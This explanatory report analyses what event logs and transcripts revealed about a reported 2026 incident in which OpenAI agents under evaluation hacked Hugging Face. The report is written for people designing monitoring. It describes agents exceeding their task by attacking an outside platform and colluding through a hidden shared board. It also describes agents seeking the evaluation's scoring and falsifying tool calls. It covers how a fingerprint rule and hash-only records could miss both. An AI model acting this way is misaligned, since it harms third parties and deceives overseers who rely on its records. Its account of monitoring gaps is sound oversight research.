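In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, and that the independent evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour.

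METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Its main findings depend on text to very different degrees:

| METR's finding | What event metadata could show | What needed text |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated, used a shared message board | How many sessions used the same shared location | That the entries were messages |
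| Activity on the board peaked on 11 July | The whole timeline | Nothing |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Which sessions contacted Hugging Face | Which agents helped by planning or advising |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal answers | Nothing | The agents' reasoning |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Nothing | The agents' reasoning |
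| About 7% of transcripts contained falsified tool calls | Nothing, if the harness recorded the false call | Mismatches between commands and their output |

An alert could have come early, because more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and agents in separate sessions had no legitimate reason to exchange messages. But the fingerprint rule might have missed the board, because its text changed as agents added messages. The harness would have needed to fingerprint each message separately, or count how many sessions wrote to the same place and then read from it. Counting would probably have caused fewer false alarms, because the fingerprint rule would also have flagged ordinary shared software downloads, while few agents should have been writing to a location that others read.

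The falsified calls are harder to detect. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. An investigator with only hashes of the command and the output would not notice the mismatch. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. An independent record of the programs that actually ran, like the one described in the previous section, would be better evidence than the transcripts or events based on them.

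METR based its conclusions about motive on the agents' written reasoning. Such reasoning isn't a perfect record of why a model acts, but it is fairly good evidence here, because the agents worked hard to falsify their tool calls yet showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. If the event stream had contained only bounded metadata, investigators would have had to guess the motive, and many would probably have guessed that the agents wanted the answers.

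Having the text was not enough either. METR's team used roughly $400,000 of computing credits over six days on site, and there was so much text that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Some transcripts lacked part of the activity, and METR had to reconstruct the times in its graphs. It also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July. A numbered closing event for each session, with a reason such as "time limit", "crash" or "stopped by operator", could have shown why without any text.
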